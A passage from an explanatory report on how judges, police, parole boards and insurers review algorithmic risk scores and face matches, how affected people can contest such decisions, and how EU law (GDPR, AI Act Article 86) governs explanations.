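In Dane County, the judges did better than the tool, which is compatible with these findings because the two studies make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's recommendations as issued, including the local formula that made them harsher than the judges' decisions. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail too often if officials set its threshold too low. The studies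 also covered different tools, places and judges, and if judges in one city vary this much in skill, the average could easily differ between two places.

This variation makes it hard to set a single rule for human oversight. If a court made every judge follow the algorithm, it would lose the overrides of its best judges, but if it let every judge override freely, the other judges would keep making mistakes. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts matter, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail. A court could also send each judge the results of her own overrides, though she would still see outcomes only for the people she released.

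### Recommendations that protect judges from blame

A risk tool can supply a prediction, such as "moderate risk," or a recommendation, such as "no cash bail." *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment in Kentucky to separate the effects of the two. Kentucky judges already had access to risk predictions when a new policy in June 2011 added a recommendation against money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. The scoring method stayed the same.

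Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions without money bail became about 50 percent more common in the low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of this increase may have come from the predictions, because the policy also required judges to consider them, and some had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the other 20 percent, she estimated that the recommendation itself made decisions without money bail 30 to 40 percent more common in cases just below the high-risk cutoff.

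She also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a score to see that these people are low-risk, but decisions without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone on her own initiative and he commits a crime, the public may hold her responsible. If she followed an official recommendation, some of the blame goes to whoever designed it. This reverses the moral crumple zone, in which the human reviewer takes the blame for a machine's failure. The Kentucky results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because judges may also have read the recommendation as an instruction from the state.

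Interviews provide some evidence that judges use scores to defend their decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) drew on interviews with 27 judges in four large American courts and found that they cited risk scores selectively, to justify stricter conditions. Hearings there most often lasted about five minutes, and judges faced heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. If a judge cites a score only when it supports detention, the score adds authority to the decision without checking it.

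Such effects may fade. Esthappan cites Megan Stevenson's finding that Kentucky judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then fell just as sharply, as officials' initial support for it waned.

### Override rates in New York and in immigration detention

New York City judges override their pretrial release tool in many cases. The tool predicts whether a defendant will return to court and may recommend release on recognizance, which means release without bail or other conditions. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The rates below come from Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds*.

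| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judge granted release | Judge followed a recommendation to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% | 83% |

These rates alone don't show how many overrides were mistakes. The tool predicts court attendance, not violence, so a judge may accept its prediction and still refuse release for fear of a new attack. That fear would be a doubtful reason for an override, however, because New York law focuses on whether defendants will return to court.

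In New York City, judges in nonviolent felony cases followed a pretrial assessment tool's recommendations to release defendants 72 percent of the time in the Bronx but only about 40 percent of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Unless the defendants differ greatly in ways the tool misses, people who are about equally likely to return to court are getting different decisions depending on the borough. Across all charges, the tool recommended release at nearly equal rates for Black, Hispanic and white defendants (87, 88 and 85 percent). In violent felony cases, judges released 26 percent of Black defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of white defendants.

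Judges also tended to override the tool when a defendant had previous warrants or convictions. The score already included these, so judges may have counted them twice. Rudin expects readable scores to prevent this kind of mistake, because a judge can see what the score covers. New York's tool is readable. According to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment*, the tool's factors and formulas are public, and people can inspect, challenge and correct an individual assessment. The agency explains elsewhere that the report judges receive also shows how the tool arrived at the score and recommendation.

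Dane County's judges also had the PSA's inputs on a printout, and their decisions did not become more accurate. Neither court compared a readable score with an opaque one, so readability may have helped a little. But it was not enough to produce good overrides, and a judge who reads every line of a score can still give too much weight to an old warrant.

Immigration officers seem to have followed their tool more closely. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool to help decide whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. Albright describes research by David Hausman, who found that ICE's release rate fell by 50 percent after the agency removed the tool's option to recommend release. Officers could have kept releasing the same kinds of people by overriding the tool, but a fall of this size means they often did not.

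The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the recommendations may not be the only cause of the fall. The case still shows a danger of relying on human review. If reviewers usually go along with a tool, whoever controls its settings can change thousands of decisions without changing the law or the reviewers' formal powers.

### How much the tools change overall

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on courts and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite an analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They found that judges often overrode the tools, and found no evidence that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations declined over time.

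Kentucky's 30 to 40 percent increase is hard to call modest, although it concerns only one kind of decision in borderline cases. The Dane County findings suggest how the two results could be reconciled, since a tool can change many bail decisions and still have almost no effect on crime or missed court dates. The conclusion about overreliance also applies to courts, where judges are independent and lawyers can argue against a score. It may not hold for immigration officers, who work for the agency that sets the tool's recommendations.

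### Checking a face match

When police use facial recognition to identify a suspect, the software compares an image, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the faces that look most similar. Some face will rank first even if the culprit is not in the database, so police should treat a match as a lead to investigate and not as an identification.

Officers first check a facial recognition match by comparing the two faces, but this can easily miss a wrong match. Suppose a database contains a million people, and one innocent person in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a careful observer. The database then contains about ten such people, and the software is designed to find them. An officer is likely to accept a wrong match because the faces look alike, which is also why the software produced it. A witness who picks the same face from a photo lineup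 may be making the same mistake. Police need evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone records, an alibi or stolen goods.

Detroit police did not have such evidence when they arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his old driver's license photo. A detective put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft. She chose Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. The two people who had nominally checked the match had both relied on his resemblance to a figure in a blurry video.

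Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or a lineup that directly follows one. This rule addresses the weakness in the case better than a general requirement for human review would, because it specifies the kind of evidence the reviewer must find.

Comparing the faces before learning the software's answer might also help officers. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested several versions of this idea with online participants in Germany. The participants decided whether two pictures of male faces showed the same man. The AI was right about 92.5 percent of the pairs.

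In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's answer immediately or could ask for it. When they could ask, they did so in about 27 percent of cases and usually followed the answer. They were about equally accurate under both arrangements. People seem to ask when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to recognize a wrong answer.

A second experiment added a similarity score, a percentage showing how alike the software rates two faces. This simple form of explanation did not improve accuracy. When the AI was right, people who asked for the score did worse than those who did not, probably because they asked when they already doubted the answer. Like a sepsis score, the percentage is easy to misread, since 75 percent similarity does not mean a 75 percent chance that the faces belong to the same person.

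In the third experiment, 86 people either saw the AI's answer from the start or made their own decision first. If they decided first, they saw the AI's answer only when it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their minds. The published figures are detailed enough to calculate s and f.

| Arrangement | AI errors corrected (s) | Correct outputs spoiled (f) | Errors per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
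| AI answer shown from the start | 72% | 6.0% | 77 |
| AI answer shown only after disagreement | 62% | 4.3% | 68 |
| AI alone | – | – | 75 |

Showing people the AI's answer only when it differed from their own produced the fewest errors, though the difference from showing it immediately was not statistically significant. People changed fewer correct outputs to wrong ones, but they also corrected fewer of the AI's errors. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, they had independently made the same mistake, so they saw no disagreement and had no reason to look again.

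That weakness would matter more in police work. Half of the pairs in the experiment showed the same man, and the researchers did not search a large database for the most convincing lookalikes. A police search does, so an officer who decides first will probably share the software's mistakes more often than these participants did. Agreement between the officer and the software would then be weak evidence of guilt.

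The participants were also ordinary members of the public. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining the separate judgments of one trained facial examiner and an algorithm gave perfect accuracy on the test images. A police force could do the same by having an examiner rate the faces before seeing the software's score, then combining the two. Even a perfect comparison would only identify the person in the picture, and detectives would still have to find out whether that person committed the crime.

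## How an affected person can contest a decision and have it amended

Doctors, judges and police officers leave many of an AI's errors uncorrected, so the patient or defendant may be the last person who can catch one. She is often well placed to do it, because she knows whether she really missed a court date or can climb her own stairs. To turn that knowledge into a new decision, she needs six things to happen:

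1. The institution tells her that it used an AI output, and for which decision.
2. It shows her the output, the data behind it and any explanation it has.
3. She gets time to respond, and help from someone who understands the process.
4. A reviewer with the power to reverse the decision looks at her evidence.
5. The reviewer gives written reasons.
6. Whoever holds a copy of the error corrects it.

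A patient who thinks her doctor alone chose her discharge date will argue with the doctor without asking to see what the software predicted. Having time to respond matters just as much. The pretrial hearings Esthappan studied usually lasted about five minutes, so a defendant who first sees his score there has no time to get a court record to disprove it. Written reasons let the person appeal to a higher body and let the institution count recurring problems.

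### A false entry in a bail score

In a hypothetical county, a risk tool recommends detention at 5 points or more. Police arrest a man for driving with a suspended license, and the tool gives him 6 points: 3 for a pending charge, 1 for an earlier conviction and 2 for a missed hearing. His lawyer gets the scoring sheet the evening before the bail hearing. The sheet lists the points that came from each entry, which makes it a simple feature attribution.

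The man says he never missed a hearing. The court's docket shows that a judge had moved the hearing by a week and that he came on the new date, but the pretrial office's database still lists him as absent on the old one. Without the 2 points for that absence, his score is 4. The judge reads the docket, disregards the database entry and releases him.

The attribution showed the lawyer that the entry existed and that its contribution was large enough to change the recommendation. A plain list of inputs would have shown her only that it existed. The attribution did not show that the entry was false, and its largest item, the pending charge, was accurate. The man's memory identified which entry to check, the docket confirmed that he was right, and the judge had the authority to release him and did so. Without that authority, he would have stayed in jail even with proof that the entry was false.

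If the entry had been worth 1 point, correcting it would have lowered his score only to 5, and he would have needed a different argument. With a complex model, his lawyer could not calculate the corrected score by subtracting the entry's SHAP value. Someone would have to run the model again with the corrected entry.

His release also leaves the false entry in the pretrial office's database, and the police and prosecutors may have copied it. Unless someone corrects every copy, his next arrest will produce the same 2 points. The decision log, however, should keep the original value, because that is what the judge saw, and add a dated correction beside it.

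### What explanations can prove

Often the data about a person are correct, but she believes that the model has misjudged her. Many legal scholars and computer scientists have hoped that post-hoc explanations would help her prove this. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanations, even when combined with sound common sense, can establish only that the model errs somewhere near her case, not that it misjudged her.

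A counterfactual explanation can conflict with the intuition that similar people deserve similar treatment. Suppose a defendant learns that the model would have recommended release if he had been one month older. If a month should make no difference, the model is wrong about either him or an otherwise identical defendant who is one month older. The mistake may be releasing the older defendant, so the explanation alone doesn't show that the younger one should be released.

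A LIME explanation can contradict the intuition that an input should push risk in one direction. Suppose it shows that a second missed hearing lowers the predicted risk. The true risk might be 70 percent with one missed hearing and 75 percent with two, while the model estimates 80 percent and 75 percent. The first estimate is wrong, but if the court detains everyone above 50 percent, both decisions are still correct. This contradiction is weaker evidence than the counterfactual because it can occur even when every decision is correct.

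An anchor can conflict with a person's view of what should decide their case. A defendant may think that a steady job and a clean record are enough to justify release, while the anchor shows that the model recommends detention in 95 percent of nearby cases with a pending charge. If more than 5 percent of all nearby cases have the job, the clean record and the pending charge, the anchor has too few exceptions to include them all. The model must then be recommending detention for someone who should be released by the defendant's standard, though perhaps not for this defendant.

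Nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, so an institution can concede all of this without changing its decision. The intuitions may also be wrong. For example, an abnormally low temperature can be a sign of sepsis, so a doctor would be wrong to expect the risk to rise steadily with temperature.

### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the institution's own standards. They choose those standards because people settle most disputes by negotiating with the institution rather than going to court. For example, a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay has its own reason to listen to an applicant who can show that she will repay.

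One kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random number that starts the process, and other choices would have produced models that perform about as well overall but differ on individuals. Suppose a developer trains 100 models by the same process, and 70 recommend detaining a defendant while 30 recommend releasing him. The recorded facts support only one of these answers. If they support detention, 30 models are wrong, and if they support release, 70 are. A model drawn at random from the process therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about him:

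chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share recommending detention, share recommending release)

The court should tell the defendant about a split like this. It is less clear that the court should release him because of it, since most of the models still favor detention. A 70–30 split seems a better reason for a judge to decide the case again without the recommendation. Agreement among the models would be weak evidence that the recommendation is right, because 100 models trained on the same skewed arrest records can all make the same mistake. The formula also applies only to models from one training process, so the shoplifter could not use it to compare the CORELS rules with his Public Safety Assessment score.

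Decisions based on wrong input values are simpler to contest. If the person can prove the right value, and the model gives a different decision with it, the decision should change. An institution that replied that the model might be wrong even with the right value would be casting doubt on the model it relies on. To gather this evidence, the person needs to see their data and try a limited number of alternative inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

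The remaining kind is a relevant fact that the model never considered and that outweighs the score. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who answers her professor's accusation of cheating with handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The professor would take these into account, and they want the same when an algorithm decides. A defendant might show that he missed a hearing because he was in surgery. The model may have handled its inputs perfectly, but the decision is still wrong given the new fact.

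Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that making the best possible use of more information leads, on average, to no more errors than making the best possible use of less. Real reviewers don't use information that well, and Angelova and colleagues found that extra information mostly distracted the weaker judges. So a right to submit new facts helps most when the reviewer knows which ones matter, and the person who submits them must explain why they do.

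In their theory, Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that both sides want the right answer. They acknowledge that this is untrue in many disputes, and leave open who should then supply the evidence and who should mediate. They set aside moral objections too, such as a claim that the detention threshold is too low.

### Several questions instead of one answer

Huang and Grote examine which mistakes a counterfactual explanation can reveal, and it works best for discrimination. If the explanation shows a man that a model would have offered him an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has evidence about his own case, not only about a similar person's. This gives him moral and legal grounds for a challenge that the argument about errors in similar cases does not cover.

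The affected person still has to receive the right counterfactual. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With three characteristics that should not affect the decision, there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. The institution has no reason to volunteer the combination that reveals discrimination.

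Even a revealing counterfactual may need support from other facts. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. Besides showing that a better test result would have won him an interview, he had to show that his illness had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work.

Counterfactuals can sometimes help a person show that a generally reliable model does not fit their case. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for a man named Yaojun, and the explanation is that he is vegan. The link is reasonable because vegan diets often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation is useful to him only because he knows some medicine.

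Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find clerical errors. If a bank has recorded a mortgage applicant's debts incorrectly, a counterfactual about her debts might help her discover the mistake, but she might just as easily receive one about her savings. The bank could instead show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and previous challenges. Behm might not have thought to ask about the personality test, but a case worker who knew his history could have suggested it. Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions, because someone who asks enough of them can reconstruct a model or infer private information from it. A limit makes the case worker more valuable, since a person with only five questions needs to choose them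 well. The limit is unnecessary for a tool whose point values are public, such as the Public Safety Assessment.

The two proposals are compatible if a challenge has two stages. A suspicious counterfactual can meet Huang and Grote's lower standard and start a review. The reviewer can then look for a false entry, an overlooked fact or disagreement among models before deciding whether to reverse the decision.

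### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

*Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, includes details that change the lesson of Glenn Rodríguez's case, which is usually told as a story about secrecy. Her shorter article, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (New York Times, 2017), gives the familiar version, in which Rodríguez, without the formula, could neither explain the effect of the error on his COMPAS form nor persuade anyone to correct it.

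Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery in which an employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had taken college classes, trained service dogs for wounded veterans and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016, New York's parole board denied him parole, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct."

He traced the score to question 19, where the evaluator judges whether a prisoner seems to have "notable disciplinary issues." His evaluator had ticked yes. The official disciplinary record is a separate input, so some men with recent violence on their records had low scores because their evaluators had ticked no.

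Northpointe would not reveal how much the answer counted, so Rodríguez compared forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 when he was reassessed and only that answer changed, from yes to no. The comparisons in effect gave Rodríguez what-if access, because the other men's forms supplied the alternative inputs. This was far more than a suspicion, although the second man's other answers may have differed from Rodríguez's.

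It also convinced the prison's rehabilitation coordinator, who wrote in September 2016 that the answer should be changed and that "we need to make sure the original one isn't used." No new assessment followed. Rodríguez wrote to attorneys and filed a formal grievance, but in January 2017 he went back before the board with the same score.

This time the board granted Rodríguez parole. One commissioner pointed out how young he had been at the time of the crime and said he could still rebuild his life. Rodríguez won by giving the board facts that outweighed the score, which was still wrong. He left prison in mid-May, ten months after the first refusal.

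Disclosing the formula would have saved him a lot of investigation, and might have helped him persuade the first board if he had spotted the error in time. Even without it, by September he had shown that the answer was wrong and probably decisive, and the prison had agreed in writing. He still needed someone with a duty to rerun the assessment by a fixed date.

Washington Monthly also explains that a court can protect trade secrets by ordering a company to disclose its method only to the defense, with penalties for leaking it. The maker of STRmix, a DNA analysis program, already offers its source code on these terms, and claimed 54 percent of the American market. When a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to give one defendant the code for the office's own DNA program, expert witnesses quickly found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

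### Parole boards that cannot overrule the score

Rodríguez's second hearing could succeed because New York's parole board was free to depart from COMPAS. Louisiana has taken much of that freedom away from its own board. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk’* (2025) describes a state law under which a risk score makes thousands of prisoners ineligible for early release. Critics object that the law ignores what prisoners have done to improve themselves. "They deserve that opportunity to show they've changed," Pearl Wise, a former member of the parole board, told reporters, according to Route Fifty (2025). If a prisoner's score makes him ineligible, the board cannot release him early even if he proves the same achievements that won Rodríguez his release.

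Prisoners can also be hurt when a parole board is free to depart from a risk score, especially if the board explains its decisions badly. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, a study of New York decisions, found that commissioners often denied prisoners parole over vague safety concerns that contradicted their COMPAS risk scores. In 60 percent of the denials in its sample, commissioners cited only the original crime, which a prisoner cannot change or disprove.

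A prisoner can sometimes use a favorable COMPAS score to contest a parole denial. The New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021) records that the board's appeals unit vacated the denial of parole to Adolfo Rodriguez. The listed ground was that the board had not considered COMPAS or had departed from it. The reversal came ten months after the denial.

### Insurers' refusals of care

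The largest body of evidence on appeals comes from health insurers. Many older Americans get their public Medicare coverage through private plans called Medicare Advantage, which often require approval before paying for treatment. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that these plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent of the refusals and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

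Roughly 384,000 refusals were appealed and more than 300,000 of those were reversed, while about 2.8 million went unchallenged. These figures don't establish how many refusals were wrong. The share would be about 10 percent of all refusals if every unchallenged one was right, and over 80 percent if the unchallenged ones were wrong as often as the challenged ones. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests a figure in between, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. A reversal may also reflect new paperwork from the doctor rather than a mistake in the first decision.

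The same caution applies to the "90 percent error rate" often attributed to nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care she will need after leaving the hospital. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90 percent of appeals against refusals of coverage linked to the tool succeeded, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, too few to establish an error rate for the other 9,980.

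The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. A successful appeal is worth much less to a patient like him if it comes after he has gone home or spent his savings.

Staff at naviHealth may also have had little room to depart from the tool's predictions. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, or about five hours on a 20-day prediction. Employees who missed the target could be disciplined, according to the documents. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

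### The state of the litigation

The UnitedHealth case began in November 2023 and has so far focused more on who made the decisions than on how accurate the predictions were. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, leaving those for breach of contract and bad faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the question is whether it broke that promise by using an algorithm. This argument would not help a patient if a doctor had personally but wrongly refused coverage.

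Medicare patients normally have to finish the internal appeals process before they can sue. Snowbeck's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that in February 2025 the judge in the UnitedHealthcare suit waived that requirement because the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable harm and further appeals would be futile. Humana, which used the same tool and faces a similar suit, argues in *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiffs’ Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that its opponents' successful appeals prove that appealing is not futile.

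Humana has a point about the individual refusals, since a successful appeal restores coverage. But it does not help the next patient who is refused, and a patient may have to pay for care or go without it while she waits for a decision. If winning an appeal made it harder to sue, an insurer could keep a faulty system out of court by giving in to the few patients who appealed.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' judgment. The company must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool and how it evaluated and paid care coordinators. It does not have to disclose the source code, data and rules, which the court considered irrelevant to the contract claims. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal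 rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

No patient could have obtained this material through an ordinary appeal, and the plaintiffs needed more than two years to get it. The case is still some way from a verdict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that in September 2026 the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to name their experts. The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline for amending the answer had passed over a year earlier. The court has not yet approved their request to represent other UnitedHealth customers as well.

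### From one reversal to a better system

When a challenge succeeds, someone should check whether the same error affected other people. In the hypothetical bail case, the pretrial office's software may mark every rescheduled hearing as missed, so one proven example is enough reason to search the database, correct the other wrong entries and rescore anyone still in jail because of them.

Isolated typing errors need a different rule, because a few will always occur. If a county normally has two successful challenges a year over wrongly recorded hearings and then has eight in one year, it should investigate, since chance alone would produce eight or more only about once in 900 years.

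The right repair depends on the evidence behind the successful challenge. If defendants repeatedly prove that they were in the hospital when they missed a hearing, the tool's owner should separate excused absences from the rest. If equally good models repeatedly give different predictions for a group, such as people with very short records, the court could stop giving judges a recommendation for that group. If the problem is a false entry, the data needs to be improved, but the model can stay as it is. The body that hears challenges often doesn't control the data, the model or the recommendations, so it has to report the cause to the clerk, county or vendor that does.

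When few people appeal, counting successful appeals can miss many wrong decisions. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, and patients appeal 1,200 times and win 960. Outside doctors then review a random 400 of the 8,800 unchallenged refusals and find that 120, or 30 percent, were wrong. At that rate, about 2,640 of the unchallenged refusals would be wrong, nearly three times the number overturned on appeal. Retraining the insurer's model only on successful appeals would correct it using cases from patients who had the energy or help to complain, and it might still produce wrong refusals for the others.

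An insurer also has little financial reason to look for wrongful refusals. At the 2023 rates, about 90 percent of refusals stand, so the insurer keeps most of the savings even though it loses four out of five appeals. A regulator could change this by requiring the random review and making the insurer reopen similar cases whenever the error rate passes a set limit.

The cases here show little sign that successful challenges lead to repairs, but they are a poor sample because journalists and lawyers look for failures. New York did not correct even Rodríguez's own form after agreeing that it was wrong. In Minnesota, the plaintiffs asked for documents that would show whether UnitedHealth changed its processes after internal or government investigations. The court ordered the company to produce the documents about government investigations into its use of AI or its handling of claims for care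 after a hospital stay. These documents and the AI Review Board's papers may show whether anyone at the company treated a run of lost appeals as a reason to change the tool.

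## What the law requires

Laws on AI decisions impose four main duties: to explain a decision, to keep a record of it, to have a competent person oversee it, and to hear a challenge to it. The patient or defendant often cannot enforce these duties. For example, a software company may have to explain its model to a hospital, while the hospital owes the patient no explanation of her score. What the law requires also depends on whether a person or a computer formally made the decision.

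In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the data of patients and insurance customers, while the Law Enforcement Directive governs police, prosecutors and criminal courts. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and for deployers, the organizations that use them. Its strictest rules concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III or because it is a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the safety laws in Annex I.

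Most of the European Union's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| AI Act article | Who owes what to whom | Annex III systems | Medical devices under Annex I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider builds in automatic logging | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
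| 13 | Provider tells deployer what the system can do and how to interpret its output | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| 14 | Provider designs the system so that people can oversee it | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer appoints competent reviewers and keeps logs | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| 86 | Deployer explains the decision to the affected person | August 2, 2026, though its effect is uncertain | Not covered, unless also in Annex III |

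### Explaining an automated decision

The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation, but only of decisions made without real human involvement. The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting." The rest of its information suggested that she was creditworthy, which made the refusal harder to understand.

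Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The court based this reading on Article 22, which lets someone in CK's position ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The main purpose of the explanation is to help her use those rights, which she cannot do properly without knowing the reasons for the decision.

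An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving CK the formula, her own value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation. The CJEU instead held that the company's explanation must be concise and intelligible, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is adequate by itself. It might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

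Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected that general rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A similar rule in New York would have let Glenn Rodríguez ask a judge to examine the COMPAS formula, even if Northpointe had refused to give it to him.

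In an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the CJEU made it harder for companies to avoid this right by having an employee approve every output. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an insurer that almost always follows a vendor's score might have to explain that score. The right does not apply when a doctor examines a patient and treats the score as one finding among many, because she has made her own decision.

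Article 22 of the GDPR also bars fully automated decisions from using health data unless the person has given explicit consent or a law permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest. Hospitals and insurers therefore have a strong reason to keep a human in charge, but when they do, patients lose the right to have the algorithm's logic explained.

### Decisions that a person makes with AI

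Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap because it covers decisions that a deployer bases on an AI output, even when a person makes the final choice. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. She can do so only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

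The right covers only systems listed in Annex III. The list includes several uses in health care:

- Public authorities may use AI to decide who is eligible for public services, and the text reproduced by Springlex expressly includes healthcare services.
- Insurers may use it to assess risk and set prices for health insurance, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.
- Emergency services may use it to decide which patients to treat first.

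Most AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients is not on the list. Software that reads scans or warns of sepsis can still be high-risk under a different rule. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* explains that this rule applies when AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Such a system would have to meet the Act's requirements for logging and oversight, but patients would not be entitled to an explanation under Article 86.

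The AI Act can classify similar systems differently. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of software that invites people to preventive screening, such as mammograms. A public authority's software is high-risk under Annex III if it also evaluates whether people are eligible. If it only identifies people who need preventive care, it falls outside the rule on public services, as long as nobody uses its output to set priorities.

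Annex III may also not cover private insurers' refusals to pay claims. It mentions risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, which happen when an insurer decides whom to cover and what to charge, but a tool like nH Predict affects claims. If a private insurer used it to refuse payment, the patient would have to argue that the refusal was a form of risk assessment. She might do better to argue under *SCHUFA* that the prediction was effectively the decision.

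In criminal justice, Annex III covers more of the systems that affect people directly. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* gives the example of software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, as Spain's VioGén does. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, adds systems that help prepare judicial decisions. But Article 86 allows exceptions under EU or national law, so governments may be able to exempt some police uses.

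A listed system is also exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it barely affects the decision. Article 6(3) denies this exemption to systems that profile people, which should prevent a vendor from arguing that its risk score is harmless because a judge makes the final decision. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and a court might decide that a simple points table such as the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up nine published factors, does not qualify.

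### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

The EU AI Act's right to an explanation formally took effect on August 2, 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date unchanged, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date for the right. The right's wording creates two problems for anyone who wants to use it now.

Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, but the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2, 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the amended text postpones classification as well as the technical requirements. A deployer could therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. An affected person could reply that Annex III already lists these systems, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

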